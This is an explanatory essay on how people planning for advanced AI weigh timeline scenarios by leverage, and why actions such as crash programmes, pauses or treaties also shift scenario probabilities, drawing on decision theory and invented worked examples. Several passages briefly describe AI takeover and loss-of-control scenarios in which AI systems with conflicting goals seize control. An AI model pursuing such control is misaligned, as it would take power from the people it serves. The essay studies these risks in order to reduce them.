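# How acting on a high-leverage AI scenario can change its likelihood

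## Planning for the scenario where effort counts most

People who want the arrival of advanced AI to go well have to plan without knowing when it will come or who will build it. A recent graduate who hopes to work on AI policy, for example, might have a place on a two-year master's course. The degree would make each later year of work more useful, but governments and companies might settle the important questions about AI while the graduate is still studying. Many people in the field handle such choices by asking in which future their effort would do the most good, then giving that future more weight in their plans than its probability alone would justify. This reasoning usually overlooks that acting on a possible future can make it more or less likely.

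### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI with the full range of human mental abilities, but no definition is generally accepted. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills, and they test for it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition and several rivals, arguing that human cognition is not general. Superintelligence is more advanced than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every field of interest, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) repeats his definition.

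Planning for AGI can make sense even though its threshold is vague. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers cannot identify the step at which they entered the cloud, but it still made sense for them to rope themselves together beforehand.

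Many of these planners most fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves take control of the world from humans. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) briefly gives the usual argument that AI systems that can outsmart people and have goals that conflict with human interests may prefer a world they fully control. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues use the wider term "loss of control scenario" for any case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

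A timeline is the time remaining until a stated AI milestone. Two people who seem to disagree about dates may be forecasting different milestones. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were bad. His 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

A scenario is one of several mutually exclusive ways AI development could go, such as full automation of AI research by the end of 2027. Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular scenario obtains. Or, as William MacAskill and Mia Taylor put it in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), it is the expected impact of a strategy, conditional on the scenario. Leverage weighting combines leverage with probability:

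weight of a scenario = (its probability × leverage in it) ÷ (the sum of probability × leverage over all scenarios)

A scenario with a 10% chance therefore gets as much weight as one with a 50% chance if effort does five times as much good in the less likely one. A funder can use the weights to divide a budget. Someone choosing between two options, like the graduate, can use them to add up what each option achieves across all the scenarios.

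### Levin's calculation

The example of the graduate comes from *Timelines to what?* (Levin, 2026), an essay for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Levin deliberately keeps the assumptions simple. The course runs from January 2027 to December 2028, and afterwards the graduate is 40% more useful per year than someone who went straight into an entry-level job. That advantage disappears after 2036, when the rest of a CV matters more. The graduate's usefulness doesn't otherwise change over time.

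Levin begins with a calculation people tend to make. They take a median date for transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale), say the end of 2033, and treat it as a deadline. Starting work at once gives seven years. Taking the degree first leaves five years at 1.4 times the usefulness, which is also worth seven, so the two options tie. Following Ord, Levin then replaces the single date with a spread of dates, and the degree comes out slightly ahead.

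Levin argues that a planner should care less about when AI reaches some capability than about when people make the decisions that determine how AI turns out. Some of those decisions come before the capability milestones and some after. Levin relies on numbers from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt forecast roughly a 25% chance of full automation of AI research and development by September 2028, and a 50% chance by March 2031. Greenblatt's estimates of "decision importance" fall later: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that.

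These figures favour the degree. By studying, the graduate gives up the 15 points of importance that fall before 2029 but gains 18, because the degree adds 40% to the 45 points in the two middle periods. The last period doesn't affect the comparison, because by then the degree makes no difference.

Levin then weights effort by leverage, counting effort before 2029 three times as much as effort in 2029–2036, and effort after 2036 a third as much.

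| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The period with the smallest share of importance now has the largest weight. Studying costs the graduate 44 points and gains about 17, so the degree loses by a wide margin. Levin compares it to a fire: it is better to arrive at once with a weaker hose. (Strictly, decision importance is not the probability of a scenario, since both early and late years can matter within a single course of events. It does the same job in the formula, though.)

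The multipliers are the weakest part of the calculation. Levin "crudely" repurposed the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and warns that the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong". Levin thinks the arguments for a steeper ratio are about as good as those for a flatter one.

This matters little for the graduate, because the degree is the worse choice whenever the early multiplier exceeds 1.2 (15 × 1.2 equals the 18 points gained). With the multiplier at 3, the degree would have to double the graduate's yearly usefulness to break even. It matters more for a funder dividing a budget. If the early multiplier were 1.5 instead of 3, the weight on the years before 2029 would fall from 44% to about 28%, and the funder would shift a good deal of money to later years.

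Levin does not rule out studying. A master's is a fairly flexible choice, since it is still useful if the early dates pass without incident. Research aimed at a distant scenario is riskier, because the researcher also has to guess what that world will look like. Levin is also not sure that the AI safety field's overall division of effort is far from what the weights imply.

### How much extra weight short timelines deserve

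Levin condenses Greenblatt's reasons for the high early multiplier into two, neglectedness and tractability. The problem is more neglected if AI arrives soon. If it arrives late, one more person adds less, because many more people, including world leaders, will have turned to the problem and current work will have had time to produce results. The problem is also more tractable if AI arrives soon, because planners already know roughly which companies and countries will build it, with which techniques and under which political leaders, and can aim their work precisely. Risks that are close at hand may also be easier to work on productively than abstract ones.

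MacAskill and Taylor take these points seriously, and also that the risk of AI takeover is higher when AI comes soon, but they still doubt that effort counts most in short timelines overall. They compare scenarios in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, the world looks much like the present one, and one of today's leading American companies very likely achieves full automation first. In the 2035 scenario, AI has been spreading through the economy for a decade, and China has a substantial chance of leading. In the 2045 scenario, the two countries are about equally likely to lead.

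MacAskill and Taylor first reply that resources can grow over time, since money earns returns and researchers train other researchers. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the field's money and people, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate from 2027 to 2035, it would reach about two to six times its present size. They acknowledge that the movement might also fade or drift from its values, but they would include those risks in the growth rate. If AI arrives later, it will probably also take longer to advance from human level to far beyond it, which would give funders more time to pay for large amounts of AI labour to work on safety.

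Understanding would also grow, since the later dates allow eight to eighteen more years of science, philosophy and work on the problem itself. That could matter a great deal because the field is so young. Researchers began publishing in-depth analyses of some of the main dangers, such as coups carried out with AI, only in the last few years.

Neither reply fully answers the neglectedness argument, because the rest of the world also learns and spends more over time. MacAskill and Taylor say that on longer timelines there is probably less takeover risk left to remove, and fewer excellent opportunities to remove it. The crux is whether the planners' capacity grows faster than everyone else's attention shrinks the gap they could fill, which nobody has measured.

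The third and most original reply is that the value of lowering the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point depends on how good the future would be without a takeover, which may differ between timelines. If advanced AI arrives late, institutions will probably have more warning and more time to prevent a small group from seizing power. But authoritarian states will also have more time to catch up, and the world will face more years of danger from engineered pandemics and war between great powers. In MacAskill and Taylor's rough, tentative estimates, avoiding takeover is most valuable in the 2035 scenario.

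The same logic applies to work that assumes there will be no takeover and tries to make the resulting future better, for instance by preventing coups or improving public reasoning. That work achieves nothing if a takeover happens. MacAskill and Taylor think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes late, so they tentatively advise people doing this work to focus on the 2045 scenario.

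Their matching of work to timelines is therefore more varied than a single multiplier would allow:

- Well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start on takeover risk immediately should focus on short timelines, where talent is scarcer than money.
- Funders of the same work should look nearer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.
- Detailed plans built on techniques that already exist suit short timelines, and so does investing in the companies now in front.
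- Outreach to students, support for politicians early in their careers and the building of an AI safety community in China all need longer.

Levin's graduate only partly fits this list. MacAskill and Taylor's case for short timelines rests on people who are well informed and can start immediately. Someone about to take an entry-level job can start immediately but is not yet very well informed.

Ord considers slow projects, such as a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps some 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Neglectedness lowers the value of slow work further, in some cases by more than the risk of finishing too late does. Even so, Ord guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. Ord urges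 governments and academics to hedge more against transformative AI arriving early, but suspects that the specialists may already be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it.

### What these calculations hold fixed

Forecasters' probabilities moved a good deal in 2026. In the spring, Greenblatt raised the estimated chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little below 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that every forecaster on their team had come to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks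 people are updating too quickly, arguing that METR's estimate is evidence about the automation of AI research and does not show that superintelligence will soon follow.

A planner can account for all of this without changing the method. As new evidence comes in, the planner updates the first column of the table, and the weights change accordingly. But Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their forecast. The date therefore depends partly on what people decide to do, and some of them will be acting on the forecast.

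In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argues that superintelligence may well arrive by early 2028, and that most nontechnical people in AI safety are following plans that will produce results too late. Jurkovic thinks they should probably switch to campaigns that could pause or sharply slow AI development within six to twelve months, by pressing the companies directly, lobbying the state of California or, after a serious incident, lobbying the federal government. This advice applies leverage weighting fully. If such a campaign succeeds, it makes superintelligence by early 2028 less likely. The campaign is meant to have this effect, but a table with a fixed first column has no place to record it.

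Levin's table has such a column. Its probabilities of 15, 25, 20 and 40% are set at the start, and nothing the graduate does changes them. MacAskill and Taylor estimate how leverage differs between scenarios and "leave the question of their relative likelihood aside", though they remind readers that likelihood matters for the final choice. This simplification is harmless for one graduate, whose decisions won't affect the date of AGI. It is less clearly harmless for a large funder, a leading AI company or a government.

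Ord mentions US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China as a possible example on that larger scale. He suggests that by 2035 the restrictions may well have backfired, because they gave China a reason to build its own chip industry and thirteen years to get good at it. According to Ord, the White House considered this danger while drafting the rules but was focused on shorter timelines. So a policy that made sense for an early scenario may have raised the chance of a later one in which China leads.

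One recurring worry is that preparing for a race can intensify it. A government that expects a rival to build decisive AI within two years may spend heavily on its own programme and waive safety rules to save time. The rival sees this and does the same, which gives each side stronger grounds for its original fear. Bengio and colleagues call the result a "race to the bottom", in which competitors gradually cut safety precautions to gain an advantage.

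The second worry is that betting on a few actors can empower them. In a few-actor world, a handful of companies, governments or people control the most capable AI, so someone who expects such a world has reason to seek influence with whoever is ahead. MacAskill and Taylor observe that investing in the leading companies pays best on short timelines, and that short timelines also raise the risk of one company or government gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Someone who invests for that reason gives capital to the companies that could gain such an advantage.

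Either effect could be tiny. One investor's stake is a small part of what a leading AI company raises, and rival governments may race regardless of what anyone else prepares for. A planner who suspects that an effect is small still needs to compare it with the good the preparation does, which requires a formula whose probabilities can change with the planner's actions.

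## Calculating value when an action changes the odds

A planner can keep the ordinary method of expected value and change one thing in it. The probability of each scenario has to depend on the action, just as the outcome inside the scenario already does:

W(a) = Σ p_s(a) × V_s(a)

Here a is an action and s is a scenario. If the planner takes action a, p_s(a) is the probability that scenario s occurs, and V_s(a) is the average value of the outcome in that scenario. The planner multiplies the two for each scenario and adds up the products (Σ means "the sum over all scenarios"). Any scale of value works. The AI examples below use the chance of a good outcome, from 0 to 1, so W(a) is the overall chance of a good outcome, and one point is 0.01.

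### The three parts of an action's effect

For a decision, the planner compares W(a) with the value of doing nothing. Let p and V stand for the figures if the planner does nothing, and Δp and ΔV for the changes the action makes to them. Multiplying out gives:

gain = Σ p × ΔV + Σ Δp × V + Σ Δp × ΔV

The within-scenario effect is the sum of p × ΔV, the improvement in each scenario weighted by how likely that scenario would have been without the action. ΔV is the scenario's leverage, so leverage weighting covers only this part of the gain.

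The sum of Δp × V is the scenario-shifting effect. It is what the planner gains or loses because one scenario becomes more likely and another less likely, with the value of each scenario held at its original level.

The interaction term is the sum of Δp × ΔV across scenarios. If an action improves a scenario and also makes it more likely, the improvement applies to a larger share of possible futures. This term is usually very small because Δp and ΔV are both small. A scenario's contribution to expected value can be drawn as a rectangle whose width is the scenario's probability and whose height is its value. An action that increases both adds a strip along the side, a strip along the top, and a small corner piece with area Δp × ΔV.

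MacAskill and Taylor draw such a rectangle in their Forethought note, with the chance of avoiding an AI takeover along one side and the value of a future without takeover along the other. When a strategy changes both, they count the improved value at the new probability, which includes the corner. Their method therefore allows for an action changing the odds of a takeover, and holds only the odds of the timelines fixed.

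Probabilities add up to 100% both before and after the action, so the Δp figures add up to zero. Adding the same amount to every V would therefore leave the scenario-shifting effect unchanged, so the planner only needs to know how much better one scenario is than another.

### Preparing for a hard scenario

The figures in this example are invented. In the hard scenario, which has a 30% chance of occurring, two states race to build superhuman AI, and the chance of a good outcome is 40%. In the easier scenario there is no race, and the chance of a good outcome is 80%. Action A is a publicly announced crash programme of safety work that would help only in a race. Action B is an inspection agreement that makes a race slightly less likely but is useless once a race has begun.

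| Action | Chance of hard scenario | V in hard scenario | V in easier scenario | W | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.6800 | – |
| A, odds unchanged | 30% | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.6860 | 0.60 |
| A, race 1 point likelier | 31% | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.6822 | 0.22 |
| B | 28% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.6880 | 0.80 |

If the odds stay the same, A gains 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.6 points. If the announcement also makes a race one point more likely, the scenario-shifting effect is a loss of 0.4 points, because one point of probability moves from a scenario worth 0.8 to one worth 0.4. The interaction adds 0.02 points. A is still worth doing, but its net gain falls to 0.22 points, nearly two-thirds less than before.

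How large would the shift have to be to cancel the benefit altogether? Write H for the hard scenario, E for the easier one, and δ for the rise in the hard scenario's probability. If the action leaves V_E alone, the three parts combine into:

gain = p_H × ΔV_H − δ × (V_E − new V_H)

The bracket is the loss on each unit of probability that moves. That unit would have been worth V_E and is now worth V_H as improved by the action (using the improved figure takes care of the interaction). Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even shift:

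δ = p_H × ΔV_H ÷ (V_E − new V_H) = 0.006 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 1.6 points

A does more good than harm only if it raises the chance of a race by less than 1.6 percentage points. If the increase is larger, the world would be better off without the programme, even though it helps in a race and does no damage outside one.

The break-even shift is smaller when the hard scenario is unlikely or very bad. If the chance of a race were 10% instead of 30%, the same improvement would offset a rise of only about half a point. If the chance of a race were still 30%, but A raised the chance of a good outcome there from 10% to 12%, the break-even shift would be about 0.9 points. This is a problem for leverage weighting, which people often use to justify working on scenarios that are both unlikely and bad. They usually argue that effort does more good in those scenarios, and a larger improvement does raise the break-even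 shift. At a 10% chance of a race, an improvement of 0.06 instead of 0.02 would raise it to about 1.8 points.

With more than two scenarios, the planner also has to consider which ones become less likely when a race becomes more likely. Suppose the easier scenario combines a cautious world worth 0.9 and a stagnant world worth 0.6, with the cautious world twice as likely. The break-even shift is 1.25 points if the added probability of a race under A comes from the cautious world, and 3.3 points if it comes from the stagnant world.

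### Why prevention gets no credit

Action B gains 0.8 points, more than A does even in the best case, but it scores zero under leverage weighting. This is because B leaves the chance of a good outcome at 0.40 if there is a race and 0.80 if there isn't, so ΔV is zero in both rows. A funder who ranked the two actions by leverage would fund A and not B.

The problem comes from assuming that a scenario holds and then asking what the effort achieves within it. Assuming that a race is under way means assuming that every attempt to prevent it has failed, while assuming that there is no race makes prevention seem unnecessary. B does good by changing which scenario occurs, so calculating its value within each scenario separately leaves out that benefit. Much of what Jurkovic hopes a campaign to pause AI development would achieve is of this kind.

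The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Causal Decision Theory* gives an everyday example of the same mistake. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass an exam or fail it, so he doesn't study. In Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, passing is worth 20 without studying and 18 with it, while failing is worth −3 without studying and −5 with it. Studying makes each result worse by 2, but passing is 23 better than failing. Studying is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of passing by more than 2/23, or about 9 percentage points, which a student can easily expect from a few evenings' work.

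### When the state depends on the act

Levin's table of periods has the same basic form as the decision tables in *The Foundations of Statistics* by the statistician Leonard Savage (1972, first published in 1954). Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an act as a function that attaches a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. These three acts are the rows of the table, and "good" and "rotten" are the columns. The probability of "rotten" is the same in all three rows because the cook's choice doesn't affect whether the egg is rotten.

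Savage also proposed the sure-thing principle, a rule he thought almost everybody would accept. In his example, a businessman is considering whether to buy a property and thinks the next presidential election matters to the decision. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. Under the principle, he should therefore buy without waiting to find out.

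Pearl (2016) points out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that the story works because one property deal cannot sway a presidential election, which Savage assumed but never stated. In 1982, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed the story to a mayoral election in which buying the property improves the Democrat's chances. In Pearl's version, the businessman also thinks the Democrat would be a disaster for the city, whether or not he buys. Buying may then be a good deal after the election, whoever won, but a terrible deal before it, when the purchase could still help the Democrat win.

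The same is true of Action A. It is worth taking if a race is certain and does no harm if a race is certain not to happen, but it can still make things worse if adopted before anyone knows whether a race will happen.

Jeffrey had already offered a more general formula in 1965. Savage's method multiplies the value of each outcome by the plain probability of the state. Jeffrey replaced that with the probability of the state given the act:

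expected value of A = Σ P(S given A) × value of (A and S)

Titelbaum illustrates it with Jeffrey's example of a country deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will follow its lead.

| Choice | Value if war | Value if peace | Chance of war | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 | 10% | −10 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 | 80% | −30 |

Disarming is better by 50 whether there is war or peace, so anyone who treats the chance of war as fixed will disarm, whatever they think that chance is. The table uses the probabilities of someone who believes in deterrence, and with those probabilities arming has the higher expected value.

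For the believer, moving from disarming to arming has a within-scenario effect of −50 and a scenario-shifting effect of +70. Arming is the better choice only if it cuts the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points. Two people could agree on every value in the table and still disagree about whether to arm, because one thinks weapons cut the risk of war by 70 points and the other thinks they cut it by 20.

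### Evidence of a race and causes of a race

Jeffrey's formula has a flaw that matters when estimating Δp. It uses the probability of a state given an act, which measures how much learning of the act should change one's opinion about the state. But an act can be evidence of a state without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is a reason to expect heads on the second, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

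An invented case shows what can go wrong. An official in a small country is deciding whether to write a secret contingency plan for an AI race between two great powers, neither of which will ever hear of it. If there is a race, the plan would raise the country's chance of a good outcome from 40% to 42%. Without a race, that chance is 80%. Officials in this post tend to feel that such a plan is needed when their foreign contacts have grown nervous, often before they can say why they feel that way. The official therefore puts the chance of a race at 35% if they write the plan and 25% if they don't, which averages to 30%.

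With those figures, Jeffrey's formula gives a value of 0.667 for writing the plan and 0.700 for leaving it unwritten. The official should apparently leave the country unprepared, to avoid an act that would be evidence of a coming race. But a plan kept in the official's safe has no effect on whether the great powers race. With the chance of a race held at 30%, writing the plan gains 0.6 points. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, whom Titelbaum quotes, called this kind of avoidance "a futile attempt to manipulate the cause by suppressing its symptoms".

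If the official published the plan, however, the great powers might take it as a sign that others expected a race, and hurry. The calculation should include any resulting rise in the odds.

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1981, first published in 1978) proposed the remedy of asking, for each act, what would happen if the person performed it. Gibbard and Harper distinguished an act's value as news from its usefulness in bringing about what the person wants, and argued that the second should guide choice. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), David Lewis similarly complained that theories like Jeffrey's leave out the idea that the best act is the one the agent believes will most tend to cause good results.

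Pearl writes P(B|do(f)) for the probability of B if someone deliberately does f, which can differ from the probability of B once someone finds that f is the case. The p_s(a) in the formula for W(a) has to be the first kind of probability. If a historian found that countries with elaborate war plans end up in more wars, that correlation would not by itself be an estimate of Δp, because countries also draw up plans when they see a war coming.

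The main objection to the causal reply comes from Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. Causal theorists take both, since their choice can't change what is already in the box. Their critics point out that people who take only the closed box end up richer. The dispute changes little for most AI planning, because people worry about what crash programmes and public forecasts cause. It could matter more when many like-minded people face the same choice, because one person's decision is then evidence of what the others will do.

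### Writing the influence into the scenario

A defender of fixed odds can answer all of this by saying that the planner chose the wrong scenarios. Savage gave this kind of answer himself. Someone might object that the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, so the table leaves the consequences uncertain. Savage replied that the cook should then use four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. He thought this solution worked "in the greatest generality". For AI, the planner would replace "there is a race" with states that describe what each rival would do in response to each possible action. The planner's choice doesn't affect which of those descriptions is true, so one fixed column of probabilities is enough.

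Lewis built a decision theory on states of this sort, which he called dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete description of whether and how the things a person cares about depend on what the person does now. According to Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024), Lewis took each hypothesis to specify the chance of each outcome under every available act. The planner calculates an act's value under each hypothesis and averages the results, weighting the hypotheses by the same probabilities for every act.

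The objection is mathematically sound, and its method gives the same answers as the formula for W(a). For Action B, suppose there is a 28% chance that the two states will race with or without the inspection agreement, a 70% chance that they won't race in either case, and a 2% chance that they will race unless they sign it. These probabilities don't depend on B. In the last case, B raises the world's value from 0.4 to 0.8, which adds 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, the same 0.8 points as before. Someone who uses these finer states can keep leverage weighting and still count the full value of prevention.

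Action A also gives the same result as in the table. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the rival is watching closely, in which case announcing the crash programme makes a race 4 points more likely, and a 75% chance that the rival isn't watching and the odds don't change. A loses 0.92 points in the first case and gains 0.6 in the second, so the weighted average is a gain of 0.22 points.

Finer states therefore move the effect on the odds from the probabilities to the values, but don't remove it. A planner still has to know how much more likely a race becomes if a watchful rival sees the programme, and has to include that when valuing the programme. The leverage estimates that planners actually use don't use such states. MacAskill and Taylor's three scenarios, for example, are arrival dates, which depend partly on what people do, rather than descriptions of how the world would respond.

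Complete descriptions of that sort are also impossible in practice. Savage admitted that planning a life by listing every policy and every possible state would be "utterly ridiculous", and that people can't even plan a picnic that way. He recommended small, simplified tables fitted to the problem.

Skyrms's version of causal decision theory is easier to work with. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the planner first lists the relevant facts beyond their influence, then estimates, for each combination of those facts, how likely the things they can influence would be under each act. In the example of the watchful and inattentive rivals, the figure to use for Δp is the average of the two cases, a 1-point rise in the chance of a race. Separating the cases also helps the planner see what to investigate. If nearly all the harm from A comes when the rival is watching, it may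 be worth finding out whether it is, or running the programme more quietly.

### When fixed odds are good enough

Pearl restores the sure-thing principle by requiring that the event be equally probable under the two acts being compared, P(B|do(f)) = P(B|do(g)). A planner can then use fixed odds even if both acts change the odds from what they would have been had the planner done nothing. Suppose a government has already announced a crash programme and is choosing which of two laboratories should run it. If its rivals don't care which laboratory gets the money, the government can use the same odds for both, as they stand after the announcement. It could not treat the odds as fixed when it was deciding whether to have a programme at all, because announcing one might affect its rivals.

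Treating the odds as fixed is also safe when the scenarios are about equally good, because shifting probability between them then has little effect on expected value. It is hard to assume that AI timelines meet this condition. For instance, MacAskill and Taylor's tentative Forethought estimates put the value of a future without takeover 30–50% higher if full automation arrives around 2035 than if it arrives by 2027.

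Having little influence doesn't by itself make it safe to treat the odds as fixed. A donor who funds a thousandth of Action A gets about a thousandth of its benefit, but if rivals respond in proportion to what they see, the donor also causes about a thousandth of the shift in odds. The benefit and the shift then compare as they did for the whole programme. The result depends on the ratio of shift to improvement, which can be bad even for a tiny action. For small contributions in the invented example, each point of improvement in the hard scenario can offset about three-quarters of a point of extra probability (0.3 divided by the gap of 0.4). Being small does help if rivals don't notice small actions at all. Treating the odds as fixed is safe for Levin's graduate at any scale, since neither option has an obvious way of changing when AI arrives.

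Even a planner who tries to measure only leverage can accidentally include a shift in the odds in the estimate. Pearl illustrates the problem with a joke usually attributed to Will Rogers, that when the "Okies" left Oklahoma for California, they raised the average intelligence of both states. Both averages rise if the people who moved were below Oklahoma's average and above California's, even though nobody became more intelligent. The same effect occurs in medicine when better tests move the mildest undetected cases from the "healthy" group to the "ill" group. Average survival rises in both groups, although no patient lives longer.

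Timeline scenarios are open to the same error because a date divides them. Suppose, with the invented values from before, that the hard scenario is full automation of AI research by the end of 2027 and the easier one is any later date. An action brings automation forward from January 2028 to December 2027 in 2% of possible futures and changes nothing else about them. Those futures have a 60% chance of a good outcome either way, which is below the easier scenario's average but above the hard one's. Moving them therefore raises the hard scenario's average from 0.400 to about 0.413 and the easier one's from 0.800 to about 0.806.

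A planner who compared those averages and applied the original odds would credit the action with a gain of nearly 0.8 points, even though it does not change the chance of a good outcome. The full formula correctly gives zero because the scenario-shifting effect and the interaction together cancel the apparent gain. To use leverage on its own, a planner has to estimate what an action would do to a particular course of events, rather than compare the average outcome for each date with and without the action.

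## Valuing actions that make a hard scenario less likely

The inspection agreement in the invented example was worth 0.8 points because it moved 2 points of probability from a world worth 0.4 to one worth 0.8. Valuing a real proposal of this kind also requires estimating how much probability it would shift from the hard scenario to the alternative, and how much better the alternative is. Several researchers published figures in 2026 that are relevant to the difference in value. The shift in probability is harder to estimate because it depends on how companies and governments respond to one another.

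### Actions that change the odds

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) describes four rules that the US government could use to slow its own AI companies. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and detailed scenarios. All four rules act on how companies use compute, meaning their chips and data centres, or on the risk they run:

- In a temporary pause, companies could use their compute only to serve customers.
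- Under minimum shares, a company might have to spend 70% of its compute on customers and 25% on published safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable.
- A lag would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A risk cap might limit each company to a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors with access to its systems.

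The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, so the US could gain at most about a year by acting alone. A verified agreement with China could gain years, potentially decades. But it would take longer to negotiate, and each side would need a reliable way to check the other's data centres.

Governments and companies can also try to lower the tension that makes rivals hurry. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. If capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. The firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either pattern can last, so a change in what each firm expects of the other could decide which occurs. Restraint is harder to sustain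 if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Sharing information about progress may therefore make a race less likely even without a formal limit on speed. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the US and China.

To estimate how much such an action changes the scenario's probability, a planner has to multiply several probabilities. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a treaty by 2 percentage points, and a treaty has a 50% chance of lasting long enough to matter. The campaign then changes the scenario's probability by 1 percentage point. If the treaty would have happened anyway, the campaign changes nothing, however good the treaty is.

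### How much better a later date would be

The appendix to MacAskill and Taylor's Forethought note is one of the few attempts to put numbers on the second estimate. For each of their three dates for full automation of AI research, they estimate the chance that a future without an AI takeover turns out close to the best possible. They multiply together the chances of four things:

- no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources;
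- no other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great-power war, does lasting damage;
- enough of the people with power have good enough values to start with;
- people go on to reflect well and to strike good bargains with others who hold different values.

The results are Taylor's 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14 for 2027, 2035 and 2045, and MacAskill's 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. MacAskill's are much lower mainly because of the third item, which MacAskill puts at 16% for 2027 and Taylor at 57%. For comparing dates, only the ratios within each set matter. (Taylor's four published factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but the order of the dates stays the same.)

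These values apply only if there is no takeover. To value a whole scenario, a planner must multiply them by the chance of avoiding takeover. The note gives no number for that chance, so the table uses invented ones that rise with later dates, as MacAskill and Taylor expect.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding takeover (invented) | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Taylor's value without takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
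| Value of the whole scenario | 0.126 | 0.203 | 0.119 |
| MacAskill's value without takeover | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Value of the whole scenario | 0.026 | 0.051 | 0.037 |

With Taylor's values, moving one percentage point of probability from 2027 to 2035 gains 0.01 × (0.2025 − 0.126), or 0.000765. If the 2027 scenario has a 20% chance, safety work that cuts takeover risk in that scenario by one point gains 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.21, or 0.00042. Moving one point of probability is therefore worth as much as cutting takeover risk in the 2027 scenario by about 1.8 points, or about 2.8 points with MacAskill's values.

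This gives a funder an exchange rate between two kinds of work. If a million dollars of safety research would cut takeover risk in 2027 worlds by 0.1 points, then on Taylor's figures a campaign for delay would have to lower the chance of the 2027 scenario by at least 0.055 points per million dollars to do better. The rate depends heavily on the invented inputs. If the 2027 scenario had a 40% chance instead of 20%, safety work would be twice as likely to apply, and lowering that chance by one point would be worth only as much as cutting takeover risk in 2027 worlds by 0.9 points.

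Further delay can do harm. On Taylor's figures, moving a point of probability from 2035 to 2045 loses slightly more value than moving one from 2027 to 2035 gains. With a 75% chance of avoiding takeover in 2035, the move to 2045 would lose value even if takeover were impossible in 2045, since 0.14 is less than 0.203. Moving from 2035 to 2045 also loses value on MacAskill's figures. A delay all the way from 2027 to 2045 is slightly bad on Taylor's figures but good on MacAskill's.

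The fall after 2035 is mostly due to which country leads. Taylor puts China's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage at 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates, with about a half chance that extreme concentration of power follows. But the risk of a coup in a dominant United States falls from 22% to 10% to 7%.

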